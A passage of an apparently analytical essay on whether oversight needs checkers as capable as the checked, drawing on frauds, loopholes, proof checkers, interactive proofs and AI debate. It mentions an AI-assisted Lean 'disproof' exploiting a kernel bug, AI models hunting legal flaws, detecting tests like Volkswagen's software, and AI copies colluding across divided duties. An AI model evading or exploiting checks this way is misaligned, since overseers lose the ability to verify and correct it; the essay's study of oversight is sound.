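Their main example is the Australian constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 several members, including the deputy prime minister, turned out to be dual citizens, and the resulting crisis lasted about 18 months. The clause was already known, since the High Court had applied it to two candidates in 1992, but people were surprised by how many politicians other countries counted as citizens. Discovering this took no great intelligence, but someone had to think to check.

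To test whether AI models could find such flaws, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to make small but damaging changes to real legislation, for instance by narrowing a definition so that a ban no longer covered the conduct it was meant to stop. The models received the original and altered texts and had to identify the flaw. The best of six models, a version of Gemini 2.5, found it 10% of the time, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. Sadler and Sherburn expect human experts to do much better, but they report no human scores.

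A model that scores 10% would be useless to a lawyer who needed the right answer about one particular law, but it could be more useful to somebody looking for any flaw at all. If the model had an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw in each of 22 flawed laws, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The searcher would still have to separate the real discovery from the mistakes, and the tax experiment suggests those models did this badly.

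Both teams tested models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since, so the low scores are weak evidence that current models would find few loopholes. But finding a flaw in a text does not enable a model to persuade a court that its user had an honest purpose.

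## Sophisticated fraud as evidence

A firm that exploits a loophole can often do so openly, but a fraudster has to hide something. Fraud is therefore a more direct test of detection, the second step of a legal check. If large frauds last because fraudsters outthink auditors and regulators, that would support the claim that checks depend on rough cognitive parity. But checkers can also miss a fraud because they are not looking, because they earn money by not looking, or because they trust somebody they should have questioned. Investigators have examined the records of Madoff, Enron and Wirecard, three of the largest frauds of recent decades, and their findings make it possible to tell these causes apart.

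### Madoff: an analysis that nobody followed up

Bernard Madoff ran a *Ponzi scheme*, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He told clients that he earned their steady returns by trading shares and options, but the trades were fictitious. He confessed in December 2008. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the Inspector General of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff in the 16 years before he confessed.

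The most detailed complaint about Madoff came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, who sent versions of it to the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". According to The Washington Times (2009), Markopolos testified that he saw through Madoff's finances in four hours.

Other people reached similar conclusions. Employees of one firm that had money with Madoff worked out that he could not be trading options on an exchange, because the exchanges did not handle enough of them. They ruled out private trades too, because they could not imagine who would take the other side. The SEC came across their e-mails in 2004. Kotz also found that many private firms had declined to invest with Madoff because of the same warning signs, though they had no legal power to demand documents.

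The SEC examined Madoff three times and investigated him twice, but never confirmed his trades with an independent third party. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which shares, but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two teams examined him at the same time, and one learned about the other from Madoff. One team drafted a letter requesting independent trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. An official supervising the other team asked the institution that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades for its records, heard that his account showed no activity, and took no further action. When investigators questioned Madoff in 2006, he gave them his Depository Trust Company account number and expected one phone call to expose him, but nobody made the call. He later said, "I thought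 it was the end, game over," as ABA Journal recounts.

The check failed at detection, mainly because the examiners were inattentive. A supervisor quoted in Cooley's *Inspector general concludes Madoff investigation bungled and bungled and bungled and bungled* said they were looking for *front-running*, or trading ahead of customers' orders, because that was what they knew about. Deference probably contributed, since the staff caught Madoff in contradictions and then accepted his explanations. Kotz found no evidence that improper connections or pressure from senior officials had influenced them.

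Lack of ability mattered too. Some SEC teams consisted entirely of lawyers with little experience of options, and the investigators did not grasp the significance of Markopolos's analysis. But the parity claim is about the checkers as a group, and several of them had understood Madoff well enough. The SEC needed less ability than they had, because anyone who can read a bank statement could have understood a reply that there had been no trades. Its failed examinations helped Madoff, who cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

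### Enron: auditors who advised on the deals

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, examined its dealings with partnerships that its own employees ran. Many of these dealings used *special purpose entities*, companies set up for a particular transaction. Enron could leave such a company's debts out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the company and had invested at least 3% of the value of the company's assets, at real risk of loss.

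In 1997 Enron needed an independent investor for an entity called Chewco and could not find one. It financed Chewco almost entirely with borrowed money and still kept the debts off its own balance sheet. When Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, looked closely in 2001, they concluded that Chewco had never met the 3% rule for outside equity. Correcting this and a similar mistake added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt for each year from 1997 to 2000.

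Enron later used a more ingenious group of entities, the Raptors. A company can *hedge* an investment by paying an outsider to bear any loss in its value. Enron hedged its investments with the Raptors, whose main asset was Enron's own shares. Suppose an investment falls from $100 million to $60 million. The entity owes Enron $40 million and pays with shares that Enron gave it, so Enron reports no loss, although its shareholders are $40 million poorer. If Enron's share price also falls, the entity cannot pay even on paper. That happened to two of the Raptors in late 2000 and early 2001. In the second half of 2000, the Raptors accounted for more than 80% of Enron's reported pre-tax earnings.

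Andersen helped structure these transactions and then approved them. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, managed the partnerships that traded with Enron and made at least $30 million from them. The board knew he would be on both sides of the deals and approved the arrangement subject to special controls. But the executives who were supposed to review the deals took a narrow view of their duties, and nobody asked Fastow what he was earning until journalists wrote about him in October 2001.

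Detection failed at Enron too, but incentives seem to have mattered more than in the Madoff case, because the auditor was earning fees from the deals it had to judge. The board was also too deferential. Complexity did help deceive outsiders. Powers and colleagues describe the Raptors as extraordinarily complex and Enron's published notes on the partnerships as obtuse, so an able investor could have read every word of the notes without learning what was going on. The auditor was in a much better position to find out.

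Andersen disputed this account. Its spokesman called the findings self-serving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, and its chief executive had testified that Enron withheld vital information about Chewco. The criticism has some merit, because Enron's board had appointed the investigators, one of whom had been a director during the period, and they could not compel anyone to testify. But if Andersen was right about Chewco, its problem there was a lack of information rather than a lack of intelligence.

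### Wirecard: a balance that nobody confirmed

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The money was supposed to be in trust accounts in Asia, where partner companies processed card payments on Wirecard's behalf. On paper, this business produced half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*.

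An auditor can check a bank balance by asking the bank. Wirecard's auditor, EY, reportedly relied from 2016 to 2018 on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee who supposedly looked after the money. Fortune (2020) reported that the bank in Singapore later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever held such an account there.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second accounting firm, KPMG, in October 2019, after the Financial Times had published allegations of false accounts. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) traced €85 million of the partners' payments to bank statements. The firm could find only the trustee's own confirmations for about €1 billion more, and the trustee had stopped answering Wirecard's enquiries. It also saw letters in which two banks confirmed balances for the end of 2019, but would not vouch for them until the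 responsible offices at the banks had replied directly to KPMG. KPMG's accountants had much the same training as EY's, but they demanded stronger evidence because they had been asked to investigate specific accusations.

EY has said that the fraud deceived it, and Wirecard did work to deceive people. Its former head of accounting admitted forging documents that KPMG had requested, though he denied any part in the wider fraud, according to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022). But forgery requires boldness more than exceptional intelligence, and an auditor can detect it by writing directly to the bank. A special investigator for the German parliament found that EY had missed signs of fraud and accepted executives' word on key questions.

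The main causes were therefore deference and inattention. Germany's financial regulator was even more deferential. In 2019 it banned *short-selling* of Wirecard's shares (betting that their price will fall). The Independent reported that the ban made Wirecard's claim that speculators were manipulating its share price more credible. In the criminal case, the judges rejected former chief executive Markus Braun's claim that he was himself a victim in September 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Their verdict on him and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, as Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

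### Accomplices who may talk

People who expose fraud are often not the ones whose job is to detect it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended on a wider group that included employees, journalists and industry regulators, rather than on investors, the SEC and auditors. People were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to inside information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation made little difference, except to journalists covering large cases.

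An employee who reports a false invoice only has to have seen it, not be as clever as the director who thought of it. At Wirecard, a whistleblower's allegations about accounting in India led EY's own anti-fraud team to investigate before EY signed off the 2016 accounts, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. In March 2008 an informant told the SEC that Madoff kept two sets of records.

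Human fraudsters find it hard to avoid this danger because large frauds take a lot of work. Somebody has to forge the statements and answer the auditors' questions. Suppose each of n accomplices has an independent chance r of talking in any given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for t years is

(1 − r)ⁿᵗ.

If each accomplice has a 2% chance of revealing the secret in any year, five accomplices have about a 36% chance of keeping it for ten years, but twenty have only about a 2% chance. This calculation treats accomplices as independent, which real ones are not, since they share the guilt and often the profits. At Enron, Fastow offered some colleagues a stake in one deal, and two of them each turned $5,800 into $1 million within about two months. Sharing profits this way may keep accomplices quiet, but it also creates payment records.

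This evidence favours one of the rival explanations of why checks work, that wrongdoers depend on other people. It would give no reassurance about a party that needed no human helpers. Informants also need someone to take them seriously, as the SEC's files on Madoff show.

### How much fraud escapes

Since nobody can count undetected frauds directly, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated their number from what happened after Arthur Andersen collapsed. They started from an identity of probability theory:

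P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught, given fraud).

The number of companies that commit fraud equals the number caught divided by the *detection likelihood*, the share of frauds that come to light. The records show how many are caught but not the detection likelihood.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, who feared inheriting a fraud and so had strong reason to look for one. Journalists and short-sellers searched the same companies for the next scandal. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and were exposed by the end of 2003.

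They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among those clients. On those assumptions, the likelihood of detecting a fraud under normal conditions is the rate of exposed fraud at ordinary companies divided by the rate at former Andersen clients. For example, if 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of former Andersen clients were found to have committed fraud, normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

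The results depended on what counted as fraud:

| Kind of misconduct | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 0.29 |
| Accounts that companies had to correct, apart from clerical errors | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases that the SEC pursued | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of misconduct. Combining them gives a detection likelihood of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that share by 0.33 implies that about 10% were committing one, detected or not.

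The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. On eight measures of actual or likely misconduct before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, frauds came to light at similar rates in both groups. But the sample included only 21 frauds that auditors exposed, and the securities frauds are allegations that companies settled out of court.

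The study helps test the parity claim because the scrutiny changed while the checkers' ability stayed about the same. The new auditors came from the same profession as the old ones, and Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate that in about a quarter of cases the client kept the same audit partner, who had moved to the new firm. Yet frauds came to light about three times as often. Ordinary accountants with a strong reason to look could therefore have caught most of the frauds that normal scrutiny missed.

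### The frauds that nobody finds

This reasoning applies only to frauds that somebody eventually found. The second assumption, that extra scrutiny exposed everything, is almost certainly false, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit on detection. If q is the share of frauds at Andersen's former clients that came to light, the true detection likelihood is 0.33 × q. If q is one half, normal scrutiny catches only one fraud in six. A scheme too clever for any auditor would be among the frauds that stayed hidden, and we cannot tell from the data how many of those there were.

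Madoff, Enron and Wirecard are a biased sample because each fraud had a weakness that made it likely to become public. Madoff owed his clients more than he had, so his scheme could not survive a rush of withdrawals. Enron's hedges could not survive a fall in its own share price, and Wirecard could not produce its missing cash. A cleverer fraudster might choose a scheme that never depends on producing money it doesn't have. These cases show that checks often fail for reasons other than the fraudster's intelligence, but they can't show that superior intelligence never defeats a check.

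### Tampering that no buyer could detect

The computer science paper *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a fraud that could defeat even a diligent checker. In its example, a bank sells bundles of loans, and only the bank knows which loans are bad. If the bank spreads the bad loans at random, they do little damage to any one bundle, but it can profit by concentrating them in some of the bundles.

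Suppose the bank has 1,000 types of loan, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores, and 100 loans of each type. Loans of 20 types are worthless and always default. The rest are sound, and to keep the arithmetic simple, each has an even chance of default. The bank sorts its 100,000 loans into 1,000 bundles of 100, with no two loans of the same type in a bundle. Each bundle pays its buyer €1 million if no more than 60 of its loans default, and nothing otherwise.

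| Where the bank puts the 2,000 worthless loans | Chance that a bundle fails | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every bundle | 2.7% | 27 |
| Twenty in each of 100 bundles, none in the others | 46% in those 100, 1.8% in the others | 61 |

The loans bring in the same amount on average either way, and the bank keeps whatever it does not have to pay out. By concentrating the bad loans, it gains about €34 million at the buyers' expense.

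The buyers can see which loans are in which bundle, so they could look for a group of 20 loan types that appear together suspiciously often. There are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible groups of that size, far too many to check one by one. In an example this small, the buyers could instead count how often each pair of types shares a bundle. Two ordinary types would share about ten bundles, but two worthless types would share all 100.

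A bank with a much larger portfolio could make the pattern fainter by drawing on many more bad types and putting only slightly too many bad loans into each rigged bundle, so that no pair of types stood out. Finding the pattern is then a version of the *planted dense subgraph problem*, which is to find a group of points with unusually many links between them, hidden in a large network of random links. Arora and colleagues assume that no method can solve their version in a feasible time. If they are right, buyers with real computers cannot tell a rigged set of bundles from an honest one, though a buyer with unlimited computing power could do so by checking every group.

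The bank does not have to be cleverer than its customers to do this. Arora and colleagues compare it with multiplication. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product is much harder, and with numbers of 1,000 digits no known computer could do it in a reasonable time. Judging is far harder than doing here, although it is usually easier, as with checkmate. The check would therefore fail to protect the buyer even if buyer and bank were equally intelligent.

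The result depends on an assumption that may turn out to be wrong, and any better method of finding the pattern would reduce the harm. A common objection is that problems that are hard in theory are often easy in practice, because only a few unusual cases are hard. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replies that the assumption is not about worst cases. Arora and colleagues give no evidence that any bank has rigged its bundles in this way, and admit that such evidence would be hard to find in past data. Buyers have more information once the loans have defaulted, but in some versions of the model they still could not prove that the bank had cheated.

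Even without finding the pattern, buyers can protect themselves by refusing to buy what they cannot check. They could also ask for a simpler product. If each default above the limit reduced the payment a little, instead of cancelling it, the bank would gain much less from pushing a bundle just over the limit. Arora and colleagues also design bundles that resist tampering in a simple version of their model. A public lottery could also decide which loan goes into which bundle.

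Refusing a product takes much less ability than analysing it, but the buyer has to know about the danger, and by refusing loses the benefits of an honest bundle. Refusing can also be hard when competitors are buying and the product has a high credit rating.

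## Checks that work without matching the other side's intelligence

Many checks work even when nobody on the checking side can follow what the checked party is doing. For example, a buyer who refuses every product they cannot check doesn't need to know how a bank might rig one. Such checks are the best evidence against the premise that checkers need nearly as much ability as the party they check. But each relies on conditions that people tend to notice only after they no longer hold.

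### Proofs that a small program can check

A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. A computer can do that if somebody writes out the steps in enough detail. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, works this way. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that every Lean proof has to pass the *kernel*, a small program at the centre of the system. As long as the kernel is sound, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or whether they are honest.

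On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians could not read the papers as fast as the model could produce them. About 45% of the papers came with some code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two borrowed, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel,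 the part that checks proofs, would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign.

Checking can be very quick. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche, one of the newest checkers, gets through Lean's main mathematical library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, and mathematicians ran it through con-leche. A program with no mathematical insight could therefore check a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

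The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. A person has to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem, and Xena gives an example of how easily the two can differ. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed might assume so.

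Reading a theorem's statement usually takes much less ability than finding its proof, but not always. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and one blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions.

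The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof, which an AI system had helped produce, exploited a bug in the kernel. It also passed an out-of-date version of nanoda, a second checker with a different author, because of an unrelated bug. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

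Paulson (2026), who builds proof software, doubts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that second checkers are worth the trouble, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error the first had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in the kernel and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them, which is close to a counterexample. But people were looking for those mistakes, so this does not show how a second checker would do against somebody who had studied both checkers.

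Lean's developers now supply four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent and the software running the checker works properly. Anthropic's Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's original kernel checked the proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

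### Questioning a stronger mind

Some proofs would be too long even for a computer to read. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power instead questions a prover who has unlimited power and may lie. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that such questioning can settle every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class solvable with a reasonable amount of memory.

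To see how the questioning works, suppose a prover adds up 3xy + x + 2 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 13, but the prover claims it is 15.

1. The verifier asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 4. The liar needs one whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 15, so it sends 5x + 5.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 7, at which the liar's formula gives 40. With x = 7 the original expression becomes 21y + 9. The liar is now committed to the claim that this adds up to 40 over y = 0 and y = 1, although it really adds up to 39.
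3. The verifier asks for the formula in y. The liar needs one that adds up to 40, so it sends 20y + 10.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 5. The liar's formula gives 110, but the original expression gives 3 × 7 × 5 + 7 + 2 = 114, so the verifier has caught the lie.

The liar's last formula agrees with the true one only at y = 1, so a verifier who picks y from a large range of numbers will almost always catch the liar. With 100 variables, the full sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds. Shamir showed how to turn any problem in PSPACE into questions much like these.

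The verifier has to keep its random choices secret until the prover has answered, but it doesn't have to be clever. For claims of this kind, the theorem therefore refutes the strong version of the parity claim, because the check works however wide the gap in ability is.

Most questions about a company's conduct have no such exact form. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* to try to extend the idea to these questions. Two equally capable AI systems argue about an answer, and a human decides which is right. A debater that spots a flaw can keep narrowing the argument until the disputed point is simple enough for the human to judge.

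In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious problem with debate. A dishonest debater can build an argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither side can find it in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers the latest answer. In one of its examples, an AI system defends a statistical method by claiming that most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the system says that 66 support the method. If fewer than half actually do, the number is at most 49, so the system is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a paper that doesn't support the method.

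If the system had said that only 50 papers support the method, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let the opponent win by showing that the argument is too fragile. Random checking saves a lot of work when an argument has several levels. Suppose each of the 99 claims rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more. The bottom level then has about 970,000 claims, but one random path down has at least a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of reaching a false one. If the opponent tries 200 paths, the chance of catching the lie is about 96%.

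The drawback is that the judge must sometimes reject a true answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) accepts this because its protocol, an earlier one for the same class of problems, cannot tell true fragile arguments from false ones. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right is as fragile as possible, unless someone can find a sturdier way to make it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgements only as answers to look up. Their theory assumes that the human answers the small final question correctly.

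People who judge debates between AIs still often choose the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments in which 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar developments in science and technology. After people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They were choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not help. Groups of judges with weighted votes did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. When weaker AI models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall might be due to chance.

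In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues also report an earlier comparison of four kinds of oversight, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, as the weak version of the parity claim predicts.

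### Volkswagen on the road

Checkers can also measure a party's results without examining its methods. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars this way for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They put portable instruments in the boot and measured emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, while driving on ordinary roads. The American limit was 0.07 grams per mile.

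| Car | Emissions on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | at or below 1 on most routes |

Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a laboratory. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected the laboratory test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and fully turned on the emissions controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

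The engineers did not read any code, and they did not suspect a trick, because the research group had expected American diesels to do well. Hiding the software inside a car's control unit was clever, but it did not affect what an instrument in the exhaust pipe measured.

But the laboratory test also measured results, and Volkswagen had beaten it since the 2009 models. The road test worked because the cars' software could not detect it. If the software had recognised the portable instruments, perhaps from the extra weight and the change in exhaust pressure, the road test might have failed too. Measuring results therefore protects the public only if the measurement is hard to detect or continuous.

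Exhaust is also unusually easy to measure. Scientists already knew that nitrogen oxides were harmful, the law set a numerical limit, and the gas came out of a pipe within seconds. An investor may have to wait thirty years to judge a pension adviser's advice, and even then may not be able to tell bad advice from bad luck.

### Simple rules and hard limits

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England argued that regulators had tried to match the complexity of modern banks and should have used simpler rules instead. Calculating the flight of a frisbee takes difficult physics, but a dog can catch one by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. The Basel agreements on bank regulation, however, grew from 30 pages in the first to 616 in the third.

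Their preferred simple rule is the *leverage ratio*:

capital ÷ total assets ≥ L.

Basel III sets the minimum leverage ratio at 3%. The ratio ignores how risky a bank's assets are, so there are no risk weights to exploit. A bank with €1 billion of government bonds at a risk weight of zero needs no capital for them under the risk-weighted rule, but €30 million under the leverage rule. Haldane and Madouros studied data from just before the 2007 crisis on about a hundred of the world's largest banks. The leverage ratio helped distinguish the banks that later failed from those that survived, while the far more complex risk-weighted ratio did not.

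Complicated rules need more estimates, each of which may be wrong, and they give firms more places to look for a flaw. If the 200-rule rulebook imagined earlier had only five rules, its chance of containing a profitable flaw would fall from about 87% to about 5%. A single cap can also deal with many schemes, including ones nobody has foreseen, so the simplest reading of Ashby's law doesn't apply to it.

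But the leverage ratio gives the bank a reason to take more risk. The bank needs €30 million whether it holds safe bonds or loans to struggling property companies, and the loans pay more interest. The Basel agreement therefore keeps both rules, and each limits abuse of the other.

Even a simple ratio depends on honest reporting. Before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it used a transaction called Repo 105 to look less indebted. A few days before the end of each quarter, it borrowed money against securities and recorded the loans as sales. It used the money to pay other debts, then reversed the transactions after publishing its figures. In the second quarter of 2008, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet and lowered the reported ratio of its net assets to its capital from 13.9 to 12.1, according to Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy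 examiner.

Some limits work without relying on anyone's explanations. If a bank clerk can pay out at most €5,000 without a second signature, no customer can persuade the clerk alone to pay out more. A swindler could still visit twenty branches on the same day, so someone has to add up the payments across branches. The bank must also be right that it can bear a loss of €5,000.

### Making the other side prove its case

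If the maker of a product has to show that it is safe, the regulator only needs to notice when the evidence is inadequate, and doesn't need to understand the product well enough to show that it is dangerous.

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, found the safety evidence weak and asked for more. The company protested and reapplied, but she kept refusing. She did not know that the drug harmed unborn children, which doctors in Germany and Australia discovered in late 1961, by which time thousands of babies had severe deformities. The United States had fewer than twenty known cases, mostly caused by free samples that the company had given out as part of supposed trials, which Kelsey's refusal did not cover.

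At the time, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so an overworked official could have approved thalidomide by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

The less a regulator understands, the more the default matters. Suppose companies propose 100 products, 90 safe and 10 dangerous. The regulator can judge some of each kind correctly and knows that it can't judge the rest.

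| Share the regulator can judge | On sale if the default is to allow | On sale if the default is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90 safe, 2 dangerous | 72 safe, none dangerous |
| 20% | 90 safe, 8 dangerous | 18 safe, none dangerous |
| None | 90 safe, 10 dangerous | nothing |

If the default is to refuse approval, a wider capability gap deprives the public of useful products but does not expose it to dangerous ones. That loss can be very serious, since patients also die waiting for good drugs. Pressure to relax the rule would grow with every useful product it kept off the market.

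The table also depends on regulators recognizing when they can't judge a product's safety. Applicants usually supply the evidence, and one who can make a dangerous product look safe will get it approved under either default. Boeing's 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a fault in one sensor. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the American regulators who decided what training pilots needed. Those regulators left MCAS out of their report. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. A jury later acquitted the only one of the two technical pilots whom prosecutors charged.

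*Strict liability* shifts the burden after harm occurs. Whoever causes a certain kind of harm must pay for it, even if they took every precaution. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent engineers and did not know about the shafts. The House of Lords still made him pay, and the mine owner did not have to show how the reservoir should have been built.

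A victim still has to notice the harm and trace it to its source, and the party responsible must have enough money to pay for it. International treaties on nuclear power address the problem of payment by making operators liable without fault and requiring them to carry insurance. The insurer has its own reason to inspect the plant and can refuse to cover a design its engineers don't understand. But insurers cover only a limited sum, and few would cover a harm that nobody can imagine well enough to price.

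### Divided duties and random audits

Organisations can also divide a task so that no one can cheat alone. In a trading firm, one employee makes the trades and another compares the firm's record of them with the exchange's. The second employee doesn't need to know why the first made the trades.

Nick Leeson was in charge of both trading and settling the trades at the Singapore office of Barings, a British bank. He hid his losses in account 88888 and told his managers in London that he was making large profits. The bank's own auditors warned in 1994 that one person should not control both functions, but managers left him in charge. By February 1995 he had lost more than £800 million and bankrupted the bank. An ordinary clerk with a list of trades could have exposed him. But dividing duties helps only if the people involved do not collude, and one party doing both jobs through copies of itself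 would control both, as Leeson did.

Random audits work because nobody can prepare specially for an inspection they cannot predict. If a share s of a firm's invoices is false and an auditor picks m of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false invoice is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If 5% of invoices are false, an auditor who checks a sample of 60 will find at least one false invoice about 95% of the time. But if only one invoice in 10,000 is false, the same sample has only a 0.6% chance of including it. A clever thief would therefore steal a large amount once, so auditors check large invoices more often.

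By the *PCP theorem*, any mathematical proof can be rewritten in a longer form in which a single mistake shows up in many places. A checker can then catch a false proof with 99% probability by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. Nobody knows how to keep a company's books in such a form, because an auditor also has to find out whether the entries match what happened.

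Real audits have had more modest effects. In 2003, Brazil began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption in a municipality by 8%. Much of this reduction seems to have come from officials' fear of legal action, so the lottery depended on working courts.

### Opposing experts before a judge who is not one

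Courts often have to decide technical questions that the judge and jury could not answer alone, so they rely on each side to bring experts and attack the other's. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows when this can work. In their model, parties may withhold facts but cannot get away with inventing them. If the parties' interests are directly opposed, any fact that matters helps one of them, and that party will reveal it. Even a naive judge can then reach the right decision.

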